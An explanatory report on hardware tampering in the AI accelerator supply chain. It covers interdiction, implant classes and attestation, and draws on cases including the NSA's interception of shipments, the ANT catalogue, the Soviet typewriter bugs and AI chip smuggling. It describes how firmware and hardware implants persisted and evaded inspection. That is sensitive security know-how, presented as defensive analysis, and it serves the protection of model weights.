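# Hardware tampering in the AI accelerator supply chain, and whether attestation can detect it

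## What is hardware tampering in the supply chain, and why would it threaten AI models?

Hardware tampering in the supply chain is the secret alteration of computing equipment before its buyer puts it to use. An attacker may change the software stored in a chip, swap a part, or add a small device to a circuit board or inside a cable. Intel's *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (2020) describes such attacks as beginning before the end user ever turns the system on. Public discussion has mostly concerned espionage against governments and telephone networks, such as the US National Security Agency's reported interception of network equipment bound for Syria. Tampering also threatens companies that train large AI models, because a trained model is a file, one of the most valuable things they own, and every part of it passes through hardware that other firms built and delivered.

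### The file and the machines that hold it

The file contains the model's weights, the numbers that a neural network learned during training and that determine how it responds to any input. There are often many billions of them, and whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, explained why a thief would want the weights more than an AI company's other secrets. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the weights are the product of that spending, the training data and the research behind the model. To run a stolen copy, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the plan of its layers and connections. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of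 one), and the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. This applies only to models whose developers keep the weights private, because guarding a copy serves no purpose once the weights are published.

A model's weights are used inside an AI accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are both accelerators. During use, the weights are held in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is in the same package as the accelerator chip. They have to be that close because the chip reads them so frequently. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that the machine must often load the weights from memory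 again to produce a single token of output.

A server is a metal case that holds several accelerators, one or more ordinary processors, memory, disks and network cards. PCIe connections join the processors, accelerators and cards, and on NVIDIA equipment a faster connection, NVLink, joins the accelerators directly. Cables connect the network cards to switches, which pass data between servers. RAND estimated the weights of GPT-4 at terabytes, too large for a single accelerator's memory. Operators therefore spread a large model over many accelerators, and the links between them carry a lot of traffic.

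Nearly all of these parts also contain firmware, the software that starts a device and controls it below the operating system. The server board also has a second, smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which administrators use to restart, monitor and update the server remotely. The BMC runs independently of the main operating system and can change how the server boots. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most serious that an AI data centre faces, because firmware runs with high privileges and stays in place when the operating system is reinstalled or the disk is replaced.

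### Who holds the server, from design to repair

Many parties handle a new AI server before it runs a model. The sequence below is simplified, and large buyers arrange some of the stages differently.

| Stage | Who has custody | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The accelerator's designer, with outside suppliers of circuit blocks and design software | Engineers produce the plans from which a factory will make the chip |
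| Fabrication and packaging | A chip factory, then a packaging firm | The factory makes the chip; the packaging firm joins it to HBM from a memory maker |
| Board assembly | A contract manufacturer and its parts suppliers | The manufacturer mounts chips, power parts and connectors on boards and loads firmware |
| Integration | A server maker or system integrator | Staff build boards, processors, network cards and disks into servers, and often servers and switches into whole racks |
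| Shipment | Freight carriers, warehouses, customs | The equipment travels under a label that names its destination |
| Receipt | The data centre's receiving staff | Staff compare the delivery with the order and store it |
| Installation | The operator's technicians or contractors | Technicians connect power, cooling and networks |
| Repair and return | The maker's service staff, a repair depot, carriers again | Failed parts leave; repaired or replacement parts arrive |

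Each row leaves out further companies. Microsoft's *Guarding against supply chain attacks* describes manufacturers that buy from suppliers, suppliers that buy from their own vendors, and separate organisations that integrate firmware. During peak production, a vendor may subcontract the work or switch to a less familiar parts supplier, and the firms involved do not always know that they are connected. Guo and Tomlinson judge that demand for AI hardware has produced a "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured supply chain".

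The operator has custody of the hardware only after receiving it, and even then not continuously. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Spare boards and repaired accelerators keep arriving long after the first delivery, each after a separate journey, so inspecting the first delivery does not cover them. An AI developer that rents computing power from a cloud company may never have custody of the hardware.

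### Interdiction and seeding

Interdiction means intercepting hardware during shipment, unpacking and modifying it at a secure location, then repackaging it and sending it on to the buyer. Microsoft notes that the attackers have to work quickly because a late shipment may raise suspicion. Seeding means altering the hardware at the factory or at a supplier, before it ships. Microsoft considers seeding harder because the attackers need someone on the factory floor. To get that help, they may pose as government officials, or bribe or threaten an employee.

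Sources use these terms differently. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's study of weights, counts changes made in the final stages of assembly as interdiction, although they are seeding by the definitions above. It also notes that interdiction can target a whole product line or particular units on their way to a particular customer.

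Someone who tampers with a machine in a warehouse can read the customer's name on the crate, while someone who alters chips in a factory may not know where each one will end up. But the machine in the warehouse is finished, and its maker has already tested and recorded it, so comparing it with the maker's records could in principle expose the change. An alteration seeded in the factory may come before those records, in which case the maker will have unknowingly recorded the altered machine as correct.

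### Five classes of tampering

Whether an inspector or a cryptographic check can detect tampering depends more on what the attacker changed than on where in the supply chain they changed it. The possible changes fall into five classes.

*Altered firmware* leaves every physical part genuine but changes the software stored in one of them. Attackers can also do this outside the supply chain. Guo and Tomlinson describe attackers who reach a server's boot firmware through a compromised baseboard management controller (BMC) or by renting the whole machine. Tampering before delivery lets the attacker make the change before the operator's defences are in place.

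A *substituted component* takes the place of a genuine one. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of attack patterns. Its entry *Malicious Hardware Component Replacement* describes an adversary who swaps legitimate hardware for counterfeit or tampered hardware in the distribution channel. MITRE rates the likelihood of this attack as low and its typical severity as high. A replacement part that also runs different firmware still belongs in this class, because the part itself has changed.

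An *added device that takes part in communication* is a component absent from the design that both sends and receives signals on a link or network. It may answer requests, change messages in transit, or start its own exchanges.

A *passive tap* is also an extra component, but it only copies the signals on a wire or fibre and puts nothing back on that line. RAND includes wiretaps among the ways to steal weights, and remarks that capturing the weights in transit could be the entire attack. The tap's owner still has to collect the recording. Some implants (hardware or firmware that someone secretly adds to gain access or data) could be passive or active. An interposer, a device placed between two components to intercept the signals between them, is a passive tap if it only copies the traffic and an active participant if it alters any of it.

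An *altered chip* has circuits that differ from its design, or follows a design that someone has already corrupted. Engineers call the malicious circuit a hardware Trojan. MITRE's *Hardware Supply Chain*, from a catalogue of attacks on space systems, lists Trojans alongside cruder methods, such as leaving a chip's debugging interface active. An attacker has to insert a Trojan at the design stage or in the chip factory, so this class of tampering is nearly always seeding. A well-equipped team in a warehouse could carry out the other four classes.

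### Why a state might choose this route, and what it costs

Hardware tampering is slow, physical work, and a spy agency has easier methods. Microsoft says attackers still do it because the reward is large. Implants can be tiny and look like legitimate parts, and security tools that run on top of the operating system can't detect them or altered firmware. Attackers usually alter only a handful of devices in a batch, so any odd behaviour looks like an ordinary fault. Removing the problem often means replacing the equipment. The attacker can therefore expect to keep access for a long time.

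Attackers who want model weights have another reason to tamper with hardware. RAND found that in most cases physical access to a system leads to meaningful access to its secrets, even when the data are encrypted, because an intruder can leave something behind that collects passwords or keys later. A tampered server provides that access without a break-in, since the operator's own staff bring it past security and install it. RAND also stressed that strong protection against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another, so an AI company that has secured its network can still be vulnerable to tampered hardware.

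Such an attack is still difficult and risky. The attacker must know where and when a shipment is going, and must choose among many identical machines, some of which may never run the target model. The alteration has to pass the buyer's tests without disrupting a machine that runs close to its physical limits. The attacker must then get the weights out. RAND regarded the size of frontier models as a help to the defender, because terabytes are harder to move unnoticed than a password, although an implant that captures a decryption key needs to send very little. If an implant is found, investigators can take it apart, and the buyer has reason to open every other machine from the same source.

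RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. OC1 is roughly one person with some expertise, several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is one capable professional with several weeks and $10,000, and OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider. OC4 is about 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and the resources of a state. The leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 such operations a year. OC5 is about 1,000 people with several years and up to $1 billion, which only the most capable states can spend, and only on a few top priorities. RAND also defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 to SL4 can likely thwart all or most operations of the class with the same number. For SL5, RAND required only that a system "could plausibly" be claimed to do so, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet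 achieve it.

Hardware tampering is mainly a threat from the more capable attackers on this scale. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated software supply chain attacks as feasible for almost anyone, but thought hardware compromise was much harder for OC1 and OC2, who lack physical access and relationships with manufacturers. Those ratings concerned the theft of research ideas, but the obstacles are the same when the target is model weights. It is less clear how feasible such attacks are for states. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about ordinary hacking but gave widely differing answers about supply chain attacks.

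The public record doesn't settle how likely hardware tampering is. Guo and Tomlinson state that nation-states target servers, accelerators and network equipment, but they cite two software incidents and none involving hardware. National security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. That is a reason not to read much into MITRE's "low" likelihood, but it doesn't show that those operations involved tampered hardware. RAND's remark about marginal cost seems a better guide. If a state already has the people, tools and legal cover to intercept freight, one more operation costs it far less than building that capacity did.

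### Attestation

In attestation, a device signs a statement of its identity and the firmware it runs, and someone else checks that statement against values the maker has declared correct. The device signs with a secret key held in its hardware, so an impostor without the key cannot produce the same signed statement.

Buyers of AI hardware would like to use such statements to confirm that they received what the maker built. If an attacker changes an accelerator's firmware, its signed statement should change too. But a tap on the wiring next to the accelerator changes neither its firmware nor its key, so it is unclear whether the statement could reveal the tap.

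## Which cases of interception and implantation are documented?

Some of the firmest public evidence of hardware tampering comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones. Leaked papers describe how its staff altered equipment on the way to foreign buyers, and an official history describes how Soviet intelligence bugged American diplomats' typewriters. None of these machines was an AI server, but the accounts are unusually detailed about who had the equipment when it was altered, how long the implant stayed in place and how it became known.

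### Network equipment on its way to Syria

In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published *No Place to Hide*, a book based on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. One of them was a 2010 article from SIDtoday, an internal NSA newsletter, titled *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets*. SIGINT, or signals intelligence, is the collection of other people's communications. The article's author, whose name the publishers blacked out, headed the Access and Target Development department.

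According to the document, NSA staff intercept servers, routers and other network devices bound for a target and divert them to a secret location, where employees of Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the agency's hacking unit, open the packages and install "beacon implants" with support from the Remote Operations Center. They then repackage the devices and send them on to the original address. Other American intelligence agencies help. Its author counted such interceptions among TAO's "most productive operations" because they place access points inside networks that are otherwise hard to enter. One accompanying photograph shows people carefully opening a package, and another shows a "load station" where staff implant a beacon.

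The newsletter gave one example of a beacon, an implant that contacts its operators to show that it is in place and ready for instructions. The beacon was installed during an interception and contacted the NSA's covert servers "after several months". The agency then used the connection to break further into the device and survey the network around it.

The version published in 2014 ended there. *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) notes that the German magazine Der Spiegel printed a more complete one in January 2015. In that version, the NSA author identified the buyer as the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment. The agency had known that the devices would become part of the company's internet backbone, but not that the company's mobile phone network ran over the same backbone. NSA operators had never before got into the mobile network,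 but could now automatically copy its call records, which included the subscribers, the people they spoke to and their locations. From there they reached the call records of other mobile networks in the region, and a telephone switch from which they took the content of targets' calls.

In this case, the implant only gave the operators a way in, and they did the rest remotely. Most of the data they took had passed through the network from systems that nobody had tampered with. This is relevant to AI clusters, where switches and network cards also carry data for other machines.

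Because of the delay, a buyer who watched the device for suspicious connections during its first weeks might have seen none. The author did not explain the delay, and the equipment may have been sitting in a warehouse or waiting for installation.

### What the evidence says about Cisco

Press reports, including Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* and Business Insider's *Photos Of The NSA's Secret Workshop Where It Intercepts Packages*, identified the router in the photographs as a product of Cisco, the American maker of network equipment. But the newsletter's text names no manufacturer, even in the full version, and nothing public ties the photographed router to Syria. The equipment that reached Syria may have been Cisco's or another company's, though people often describe the case as the interception of a Cisco shipment.

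It is also unclear whether the Syrian equipment contained altered firmware or an added device. Business Insider reported that the staff in the photograph were installing beacon firmware, but the newsletter refers only to implants, a word the agency used for both added devices and software. A firmware check might have detected altered firmware but missed an added device.

Cisco published its assessment on 16 May 2014, three days after the book came out. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* described the allegation as being that the NSA tampered with the company's routers and servers to send large amounts of internet traffic to the agency. Cisco concluded that the published material named no specific Cisco products, gave no information about interception or implantation techniques, and disclosed no new vulnerabilities.

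Cisco's assessment could not rule out the interceptions, since the alleged tampering took place after its products had left its hands. It does establish that the leak identified no model, altered file or extra part for Cisco and its customers to look for. Cisco could offer only general advice, telling customers to harden their networks, compare each device's traffic with what they would expect of it, and review the logs for unauthorised access and unexpected commands. These steps all concern a device's behaviour once it is running. Cisco also listed its supply-chain protections, including real-time shipment tracking and tamper-resistant labels and packaging, but did not say whether any of them had ever revealed an interception.

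Cisco denied helping, saying that it does not work with any government to weaken its products. Its general counsel, Mark Chandler, told reporters much the same. Its chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama, and the company later offered to change how it addressed some shipments. The denial is consistent with the newsletter, because an agency that takes equipment from a carrier does not need the manufacturer's cooperation.

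The newsletter's author was well placed to know about the interceptions, having run the department that chose the targets or at least worked closely with those who did. The author was writing for colleagues under a top-secret classification and had no evident reason to deceive them. The account is also specific about the buyer and about what the operators obtained. But it is internal publicity about a success, and it doesn't give the number of interceptions, the failure rate or a description of the implant. Nobody outside the intelligence services has publicly examined an affected device and, as Engadget remarked, it is not clear how often the agency did this.

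Der Spiegel had already reported the same practice in December 2013, citing another top-secret document. According to the passage reproduced by the American news site Common Dreams (2013), if a target ordered a new computer or accessories, TAO could divert the delivery to its own workshops, where agents loaded malware or installed hardware components. They then did the rest of the work remotely. The phrase "most productive operations" appears in that document too. The second document supports the first but is hardly independent evidence, since both documents seem to contain the same unit's opinion of its own work.

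Intercepting freight requires people on the ground, and a further leak indicates that the NSA had them. *Core Secrets* (The Intercept, 2014) reported that the agency had its own human intelligence personnel, under the name Target Exploitation (TAREX), to support signals collection, and that its agents worked on clandestine operations with the CIA, the FBI and the Pentagon.

### The ANT catalogue

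The newsletter did not say what was implanted, but another leaked document lists dozens of implants. Der Spiegel published this document in December 2013. It has about 50 pages, dated 2008 and 2009, and comes from ANT, an NSA division that built tools for TAO. Nobody has publicly identified the person who leaked it. *Shopping for Spy Gear* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2014), a reprint of their magazine article, compares the document to a mail-order catalogue from which other NSA employees could order, at prices from nothing to $250,000.

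Some entries are devices and some are changes to firmware. Several combine the two. The table gives a selection.

| Entry | Equipment | What changes | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRONCHEF | HP ProLiant server | Added device with a radio, plus altered boot firmware | A way back in if the main spying software disappears |
| FLUXBABBITT, with GODSURGE | Dell PowerEdge server | Added device on the processor's debugging connection, plus software | Installation of spying software each time the server starts |
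| COTTONMOUTH | USB plugs and sockets | Modified connector with a radio | Covert access without using the owner's network |
| RAGEMASTER | Monitor cable | Added component on the video signal | A copy of what the screen displays |
| DEITYBOUNCE | Dell PowerEdge server | Altered boot firmware | Spying software that runs while the operating system loads |
| JETPLOW | Cisco firewall | Altered firmware | Lasting access through the firewall |
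| SCHOOLMONTANA | Router | Altered boot firmware | Spying software that survives replacement of the operating system |
| IRATEMONK | Hard drives from four makers | Altered drive firmware | Lasting access through the drive |

#### Firmware

ANT's developers liked to put their code in the BIOS, the firmware that runs first when a computer starts. Appelbaum and colleagues explained that such code escapes antivirus programs, survives the installation of a new operating system, and can then load new spying software onto the supposedly clean machine.

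*DEITYBOUNCE*, by the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2014), republishes a catalogue page that shows how this worked on a Dell server. An operator rewrites the server's BIOS. The altered BIOS then uses System Management Mode, a state in which the processor runs firmware outside the operating system's control, to run at intervals as Windows loads. The page lists four server models and six BIOS versions, so whoever used the tool had to know fairly precisely what the target had bought.

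SCHOOLMONTANA did something similar to routers. According to the page in Schneier's *Entries Tagged "exploit of the day"*, the implant survived even if the owner replaced the memory card that held the router's operating system, because the altered code was in the BIOS, on another part of the router.

An operator could install DEITYBOUNCE either by intercepting the hardware in transit or over a network. An operator could also install JETPLOW remotely on a Cisco firewall that already had another NSA implant (Schneier, 2014, *JETPLOW*). An owner who found either tool could not have concluded from the firmware alone that someone had opened the box in transit.

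#### Hardware

IRONCHEF, by contrast, depended on interdiction. According to the page reproduced in *IRONCHEF* (Schneier, 2014), staff install both a software implant and a hardware implant in an HP server while the agency has it. The hardware implant communicates with the server over I2C, a simple connection between chips on the board, and with its operators over a two-way radio link. If the software implant disappears, the operators use the radio link to regain access to the server and find out why.

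An owner who discovered and deleted the spying software would therefore have alerted the NSA without getting rid of it. Cisco's advice that customers monitor their network traffic and logs would not have been enough either, because a radio link bypasses the network. But IRONCHEF relied on altered BIOS code as well as the added device, so a trustworthy comparison of the BIOS with the maker's version could in principle have exposed it.

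The catalogue offered a $30 monitor cable that let TAO staff see what was on the target's screen. The cable was a passive tap and did not alter the computer's firmware. USB plugs with hidden radios cost over $1 million for a pack of 50.

#### Capability and use

The catalogue is strong evidence of what the NSA could do, but much weaker evidence of what it did. Most entries describe a tool without naming a victim. A few also mention its use. JETPLOW "has been widely deployed", according to its page, and the page on FEEDTROUGH, an implant for Juniper Networks firewalls, refers to many targets. Neither page identifies an intercepted delivery.

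Appelbaum and colleagues found no sign that the manufacturers had helped or had known. Western Digital, Juniper and Huawei said they knew of no such modifications, Cisco denied building back doors for any government, and Dell said it complied with the laws of the countries where it operated. The reporters noted that some of the servers were already off the market by 2013. The catalogue contains no AI accelerators. Its developers did list newer systems for which they had no tools yet and promised to work on them, so we can't reliably infer what the agency can do now from the age of the pages.

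### The typewriters in Moscow

The leaked papers come from the attacker's side and don't explain how an owner might find an implant. The best source on that is an older case involving the IBM Selectric, an electric typewriter. Between about 1976 and 1984, Soviet intelligence used implants in 16 Selectrics, 13 at the US embassy in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad, to read what American diplomats typed. The NSA named its search for the implants GUNMAN. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the agency's Center for Cryptologic History, recounts the case using internal reports and interviews with the staff involved.

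The Soviets had bugged diplomatic buildings before. In 1945 schoolchildren gave the American ambassador a carved Great Seal of the United States, which hung in the ambassador's residence until 1952, when the State Department found a microphone inside. Until the 1980s, American officials believed that the Soviets bugged only rooms, to overhear speech. The typewriter implants captured text directly from office equipment.

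#### How the implant worked

A Selectric prints with a ball that has all the characters on its surface. When a typist strikes a key, small metal arms turn and tilt the ball until the right character faces the ribbon. Each character requires its own combination of arm movements, so anyone who records the movements can work out most of the text.

The Soviet technicians replaced six of the arms with versions that had a strong magnet in the tip. They also replaced a metal support bar with one that looked solid but held a sensor, circuits and a radio transmitter. The sensor picked up the magnetic disturbances as the arms moved, and the circuits converted them into a compressed digital code. The implant stored up to eight characters, then sent them in a short burst to a nearby listening post. It could not detect spaces, backspaces or hyphens, because the ball did not move for them, and the codes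 for some characters were ambiguous. NSA analysts used probability to work out how the Soviets had probably recovered the text.

Under the five classes of tampering, these were substituted components that worked as a tap. They read the mechanism without changing what it printed, and they captured the text before anyone could encrypt it. Many of the American searchers had expected to find a bug in the embassy's cipher machines, and one of them told Maneki that his organisation learned from the discovery to pay more attention to equipment that handles unencrypted text. An attacker who wants model weights has the same reason to look for the places where they are unencrypted.

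#### Why nobody noticed

The implants stayed undiscovered for about eight years, although American security teams were looking for bugs. The transmissions were too brief for the teams' older radio equipment to register, and local television signals in the same band helped hide them. The Soviets could switch the implants off remotely while inspectors were in the building. They also designed the bar to defeat a type of detector the Americans used to find hidden electronics, which suggests they knew how the teams worked.

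In 1978 inspectors came close to discovering the implants. They found an antenna in the embassy's chimney but never worked out what it was for. A technician also examined typewriters that year. Assuming that a bug would draw power from the typewriter's electrical supply, he X-rayed only the motor, the switch and the starting capacitor. Maneki attributes his failure to the implants of the time running on batteries, which left those parts unchanged. But her own chronology lists one mains-powered implant shipped to Moscow in November 1977, though he may never have examined that machine. His result gave false reassurance for another six years.

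The Soviets kept improving the design through five generations. Bugged machines reached the Moscow embassy in October 1976, April and November 1977, February 1982 and January 1984, and none of the shipments raised an alarm.

Soviet officials were more careful with their own typewriters. They forbade their staff to use electric typewriters for classified work. They sent manual typewriters meant for secret documents to embassies only in diplomatic pouches and stored them in sealed containers.

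#### How the NSA found it

The search began after the NSA learned in August 1983 that an allied country had found a Soviet implant in equipment at its own embassy. The device was in a different kind of machine, and people without technical training could have installed it quickly. NSA analysts examined it and judged that taking equipment apart to inspect it would normally fail to find such implants unless the best-trained technicians did the work. They also thought the Soviets were unlikely to have developed such a device for only one target.

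President Reagan approved the NSA's plan in February 1984 to replace the electronic equipment at the US embassy in Moscow and take the old machines to the agency's headquarters in Maryland, where the Soviets could not interfere. The NSA told most embassy employees that they were getting an upgrade. That spring, it shipped about ten tons of new equipment to Moscow and removed about eleven tons of old equipment.

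The planners found that the embassy had no central inventory, and the diagrams of its equipment often did not match what it had received. Before shipping the replacements, NSA staff X-rayed and dismantled every item and noted anything unusual, so that they could check each one against this record when it came back.

About 25 people searched the returned equipment six days a week, comparing X-rays of each item with images of known standards. They checked the cipher equipment first. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch and X-rayed the whole machine. The next morning his colleagues argued about whether he had found a bug or a harmless variation, since some Selectrics had memory circuits that might explain the extra electronics. They concluded it was a bug because there were so many circuits inside a metal bar. The technician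 later said he had been lucky and could easily have missed it after so many days of looking at X-rays.

Six of the 44 typewriters in the returned shipment contained implants. Finding the first had required a foreign warning, a presidential order and eleven tons of freight. The rest of the embassy's typewriters were still in use, partly because the NSA had been able to buy only 50 of the 250 replacements it wanted. After engineers took the first implants apart, they taught other inspectors what to look for. Those inspectors needed only their training and an X-ray machine to find seven more implants in Moscow and three in Leningrad.

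#### Where the tampering happened

Interdiction is the least certain part of the GUNMAN story, although the case has become a standard example of it. According to Maneki, the implants were most likely installed while the typewriters were under the control of Soviet customs. Engineers estimated that a skilled technician would need half an hour per machine. The FBI tried to trace when each typewriter had arrived, where it had stood and who had used it, but failed because the State Department routinely destroyed such records every two years. Investigators found no sign that an American had taken part, which makes the customs theory more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

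The evidence for the implants is as strong as any in this field, because the NSA had the devices, took them apart, drew their circuits and put one of the bars on display in a museum. Maneki's history is the agency's account of its own success and relies heavily on the recollections of the people involved, so it may flatter them. That affects the story of the search more than the basic facts. The NSA could not quantify how much the Soviets learned from the typewriters.

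### How the tampering came to light

| Case | What changed | Stage of custody | What the implant did | How it came to light | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, by 2010 | "Beacon" of unknown type | Shipment | Contacted the NSA after months and opened the way to call records | Leak of an NSA newsletter | Strong: the attacker's own account, but no public examination of a device |
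| Cisco router in the NSA's photographs, by 2010 | Beacon, reported as firmware | Shipment | Unknown | Same leak | Good for the interception; nothing on the result |
| ANT hardware implants, 2008–2009 | Added devices, some with altered firmware | Shipment for IRONCHEF and FLUXBABBITT | Radio access, reinstallation of spying software, copying of signals | Leak of the catalogue | Strong for capability, weak for particular uses |
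| ANT firmware implants, 2008–2009 | Altered boot or device firmware | Shipment, or remotely after installation | Kept access through reinstallation | Same leak | Strong for capability; "widely deployed" in the case of JETPLOW |
| Allied embassy, by 1983 | Implant in office or communications equipment | Unknown | Eavesdropping by remote control | Found by the ally, by means not made public | Fair: NSA analysts examined the device |
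| GUNMAN typewriters, 1976–1984 | Replaced arms and support bar | Probably Soviet customs | Sent typed text by radio | Targeted search after the ally's warning | Very strong for the implants, moderate for the stage |

No routine check at delivery is known to have found any of these implants. The NSA's operations became public through leaked documents, and the typewriter bugs were found after an ally's warning led to a search of machines already in use. The allied embassy could be an exception, since the account does not explain how its staff made their discovery. The one routine inspection on record, in 1978, covered typewriters already in service and missed the implants.

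Checks at delivery may have found implants that were never made public, so the table does not show that such checks never work. A buyer who finds an implant in a new server has good reason to keep quiet, study it and perhaps feed false information to whoever planted it, and the attacker will not announce the loss. The NSA kept GUNMAN secret until the press learned of it eight months after the discovery. The public record also omits implants that nobody has found, so the table cannot be used to calculate a detection rate.

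These accounts don't show whether attestation works, since none of them mentions a buyer who used it. Attestation is meant to expose changes like the altered boot firmware on the servers and firewalls in the catalogue, but not implants like the bugged monitor cable.

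## Has AI hardware itself been tampered with?

There is less public evidence of tampering with AI hardware than with routers and typewriters. The court filings, official statements and news reports discussed below contain no confirmed case of someone stealing a model's weights through a hardware implant, and no record of anyone finding a data-reading implant in an AI server. They do contain reports of hidden location trackers, an accusation that a chip maker built a back door into its chips, and detailed accounts of smugglers opening and relabelling boxes of accelerators.

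Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China. All of this evidence comes from smugglers' attempts to get around those restrictions and American investigators' attempts to catch them, so it is mostly about where hardware went and who handled it on the way.

### Trackers, shut-off functions and implants

People in this dispute use "backdoor" to mean quite different things. A location tracker reports where a shipment is. It needs a battery, a radio and a way to work out its position, but it doesn't have to connect to the server's circuits. A remote shut-off function lets an outsider disable a chip. It has to act on the chip itself, but it doesn't have to read anything the chip computes. An implant that steals model weights has to read data inside the machine and get it out.

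Finding a tracker therefore doesn't show that data was stolen. A shut-off function would be more worrying, because anyone who can send commands to a chip has a channel into the machine. Depending on its design, that channel might also carry data out.

### Trackers in server shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI chips that they thought likely to end up in China. *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (Nation Thailand, 2025), a reprint of the report, cites two people with direct knowledge of the practice. It also cites five others who worked in the AI server supply chain and knew of trackers in shipments of Nvidia and AMD chips from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro. US agencies have tracked other restricted goods, such as aircraft parts, this way for decades.

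Most of the trackers were in the packaging. But two of the supply chain sources described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. Another source had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers. Some of the larger trackers were about the size of a smartphone.

The US government had not confirmed any of this when The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* appeared. Dell told Reuters it was not aware of a government initiative to put trackers in its shipments, and Super Micro declined to comment on the authorities' actions. Nvidia said it does not install secret tracking devices in its products, though nobody in the story had accused it of doing so. The report is credible, given the number of sources and how well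 their accounts agree, but Reuters did not name them.

If the account of the 2024 shipment is right, someone put electronic trackers inside finished servers before the buyer received them, which takes the same physical access as interdiction. The supply chain sources did not know who had installed them or at what point on the route, so the account doesn't show that agents opened sealed boxes in transit. Someone could have installed the trackers before the boxes were sealed.

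Resellers found some of the trackers, but they may have had a strong reason to look, and the pictures don't show how many they missed. Nobody in the story described a tracker wired to a server's electronics. Still, a technician who finds a small unexplained device inside a server cannot know what it does until someone has examined it.

### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported that the chip was alleged to have a backdoor vulnerability arising from its tracking and remote shutdown technologies.

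To justify the summons, the regulator said in a statement quoted by TRT World that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking and location functions, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking, location and remote shutdown technology was mature. It ordered Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* points out that such a summons is typically not a penalty under Chinese law.

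An Nvidia spokesperson denied the charge in a statement carried by CTV News, saying that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". If true, this rules out a remote shut-off and remote data theft. It less clearly rules out a chip that only reports its location, though Nvidia may well have meant to rule that out too.

The regulator's claim remained an allegation. Its statement, as the press reported it, identified no circuit, firmware version or test that an outsider could check. The Chinese experts quoted the next day in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) supported the summons, but even they discussed what would happen "if" the risks were validated. The regulator acted about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales to China, so its motives may have been commercial or political, but that doesn't make the charge false.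 Nvidia also had an obvious interest in denying it. The reported charge was that outsiders could locate the chips or turn them off, not that the H20 had copied anyone's data.

The lawmakers' proposals are weak evidence about whether chips already on sale report their location. If anything, they suggest that the chips did not, since there is less reason to demand a function that already exists. But the proposals make the suspicion easier to understand, because a chip that reports its location to a foreign government or to its maker would contain a function that serves someone other than its owner.

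Attestation would not settle a dispute like this, because the version that the maker declares correct would include any function the maker had built in deliberately. A buyer who distrusts the maker needs other evidence, such as an independent examination of the chip and its firmware.

### Opened boxes in New Jersey

The smuggling cases are better documented because investigators watched some of the work. In November 2025, Tyler Fox, a special agent of the US Department of Commerce, swore an affidavit against Benlin Yuan, an executive of an IT company in Virginia. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) describes an American logistics firm that stored and forwarded pallets for a logistics company in China. The Chinese company's orders typically gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but not their contents.

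Whenever a shipment arrived, the client sent people it called engineers to test and inspect the goods. They opened boxes of Nvidia hardware, including the large boards that hold several accelerators, then repacked them. The logistics firm then trucked the pallets to another warehouse.

On 12 May 2025, an undercover agent spent about an hour in the firm's New Jersey warehouse and watched two of the engineers replace or cover Nvidia labels with preprinted ones bearing the name SANDKYAN, apparently an invented brand. One of them told the agent the change was for "export purposes". Agents who returned the next day found fresh tape over the anti-tampering tape on the boxes. New labels on the outside described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan and carried new product numbers, serial numbers and QR codes. The agents took away more than $30 million worth of equipment.

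The smugglers then lost custody of the goods for two weeks. They believed that the undercover agent had stolen them and, according to Fox, offered $1 million to get them back, but insisted on an inspection first. The inspectors' paperwork listed 91 H200 boards, 43 A100 modules and various other parts, and included photographs of some of the relabelled boards. Such a list helps to find a missing board, but it would not reveal that someone had changed a board's firmware during those two weeks.

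Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reported that prosecutors charged Yuan, and separately charged Fanyue Gong with hiring the workers who changed the labels. The affidavit only has to establish probable cause, so its claims about who knew what are allegations. The evidence for the relabelling and the covered tape is stronger because agents saw both directly.

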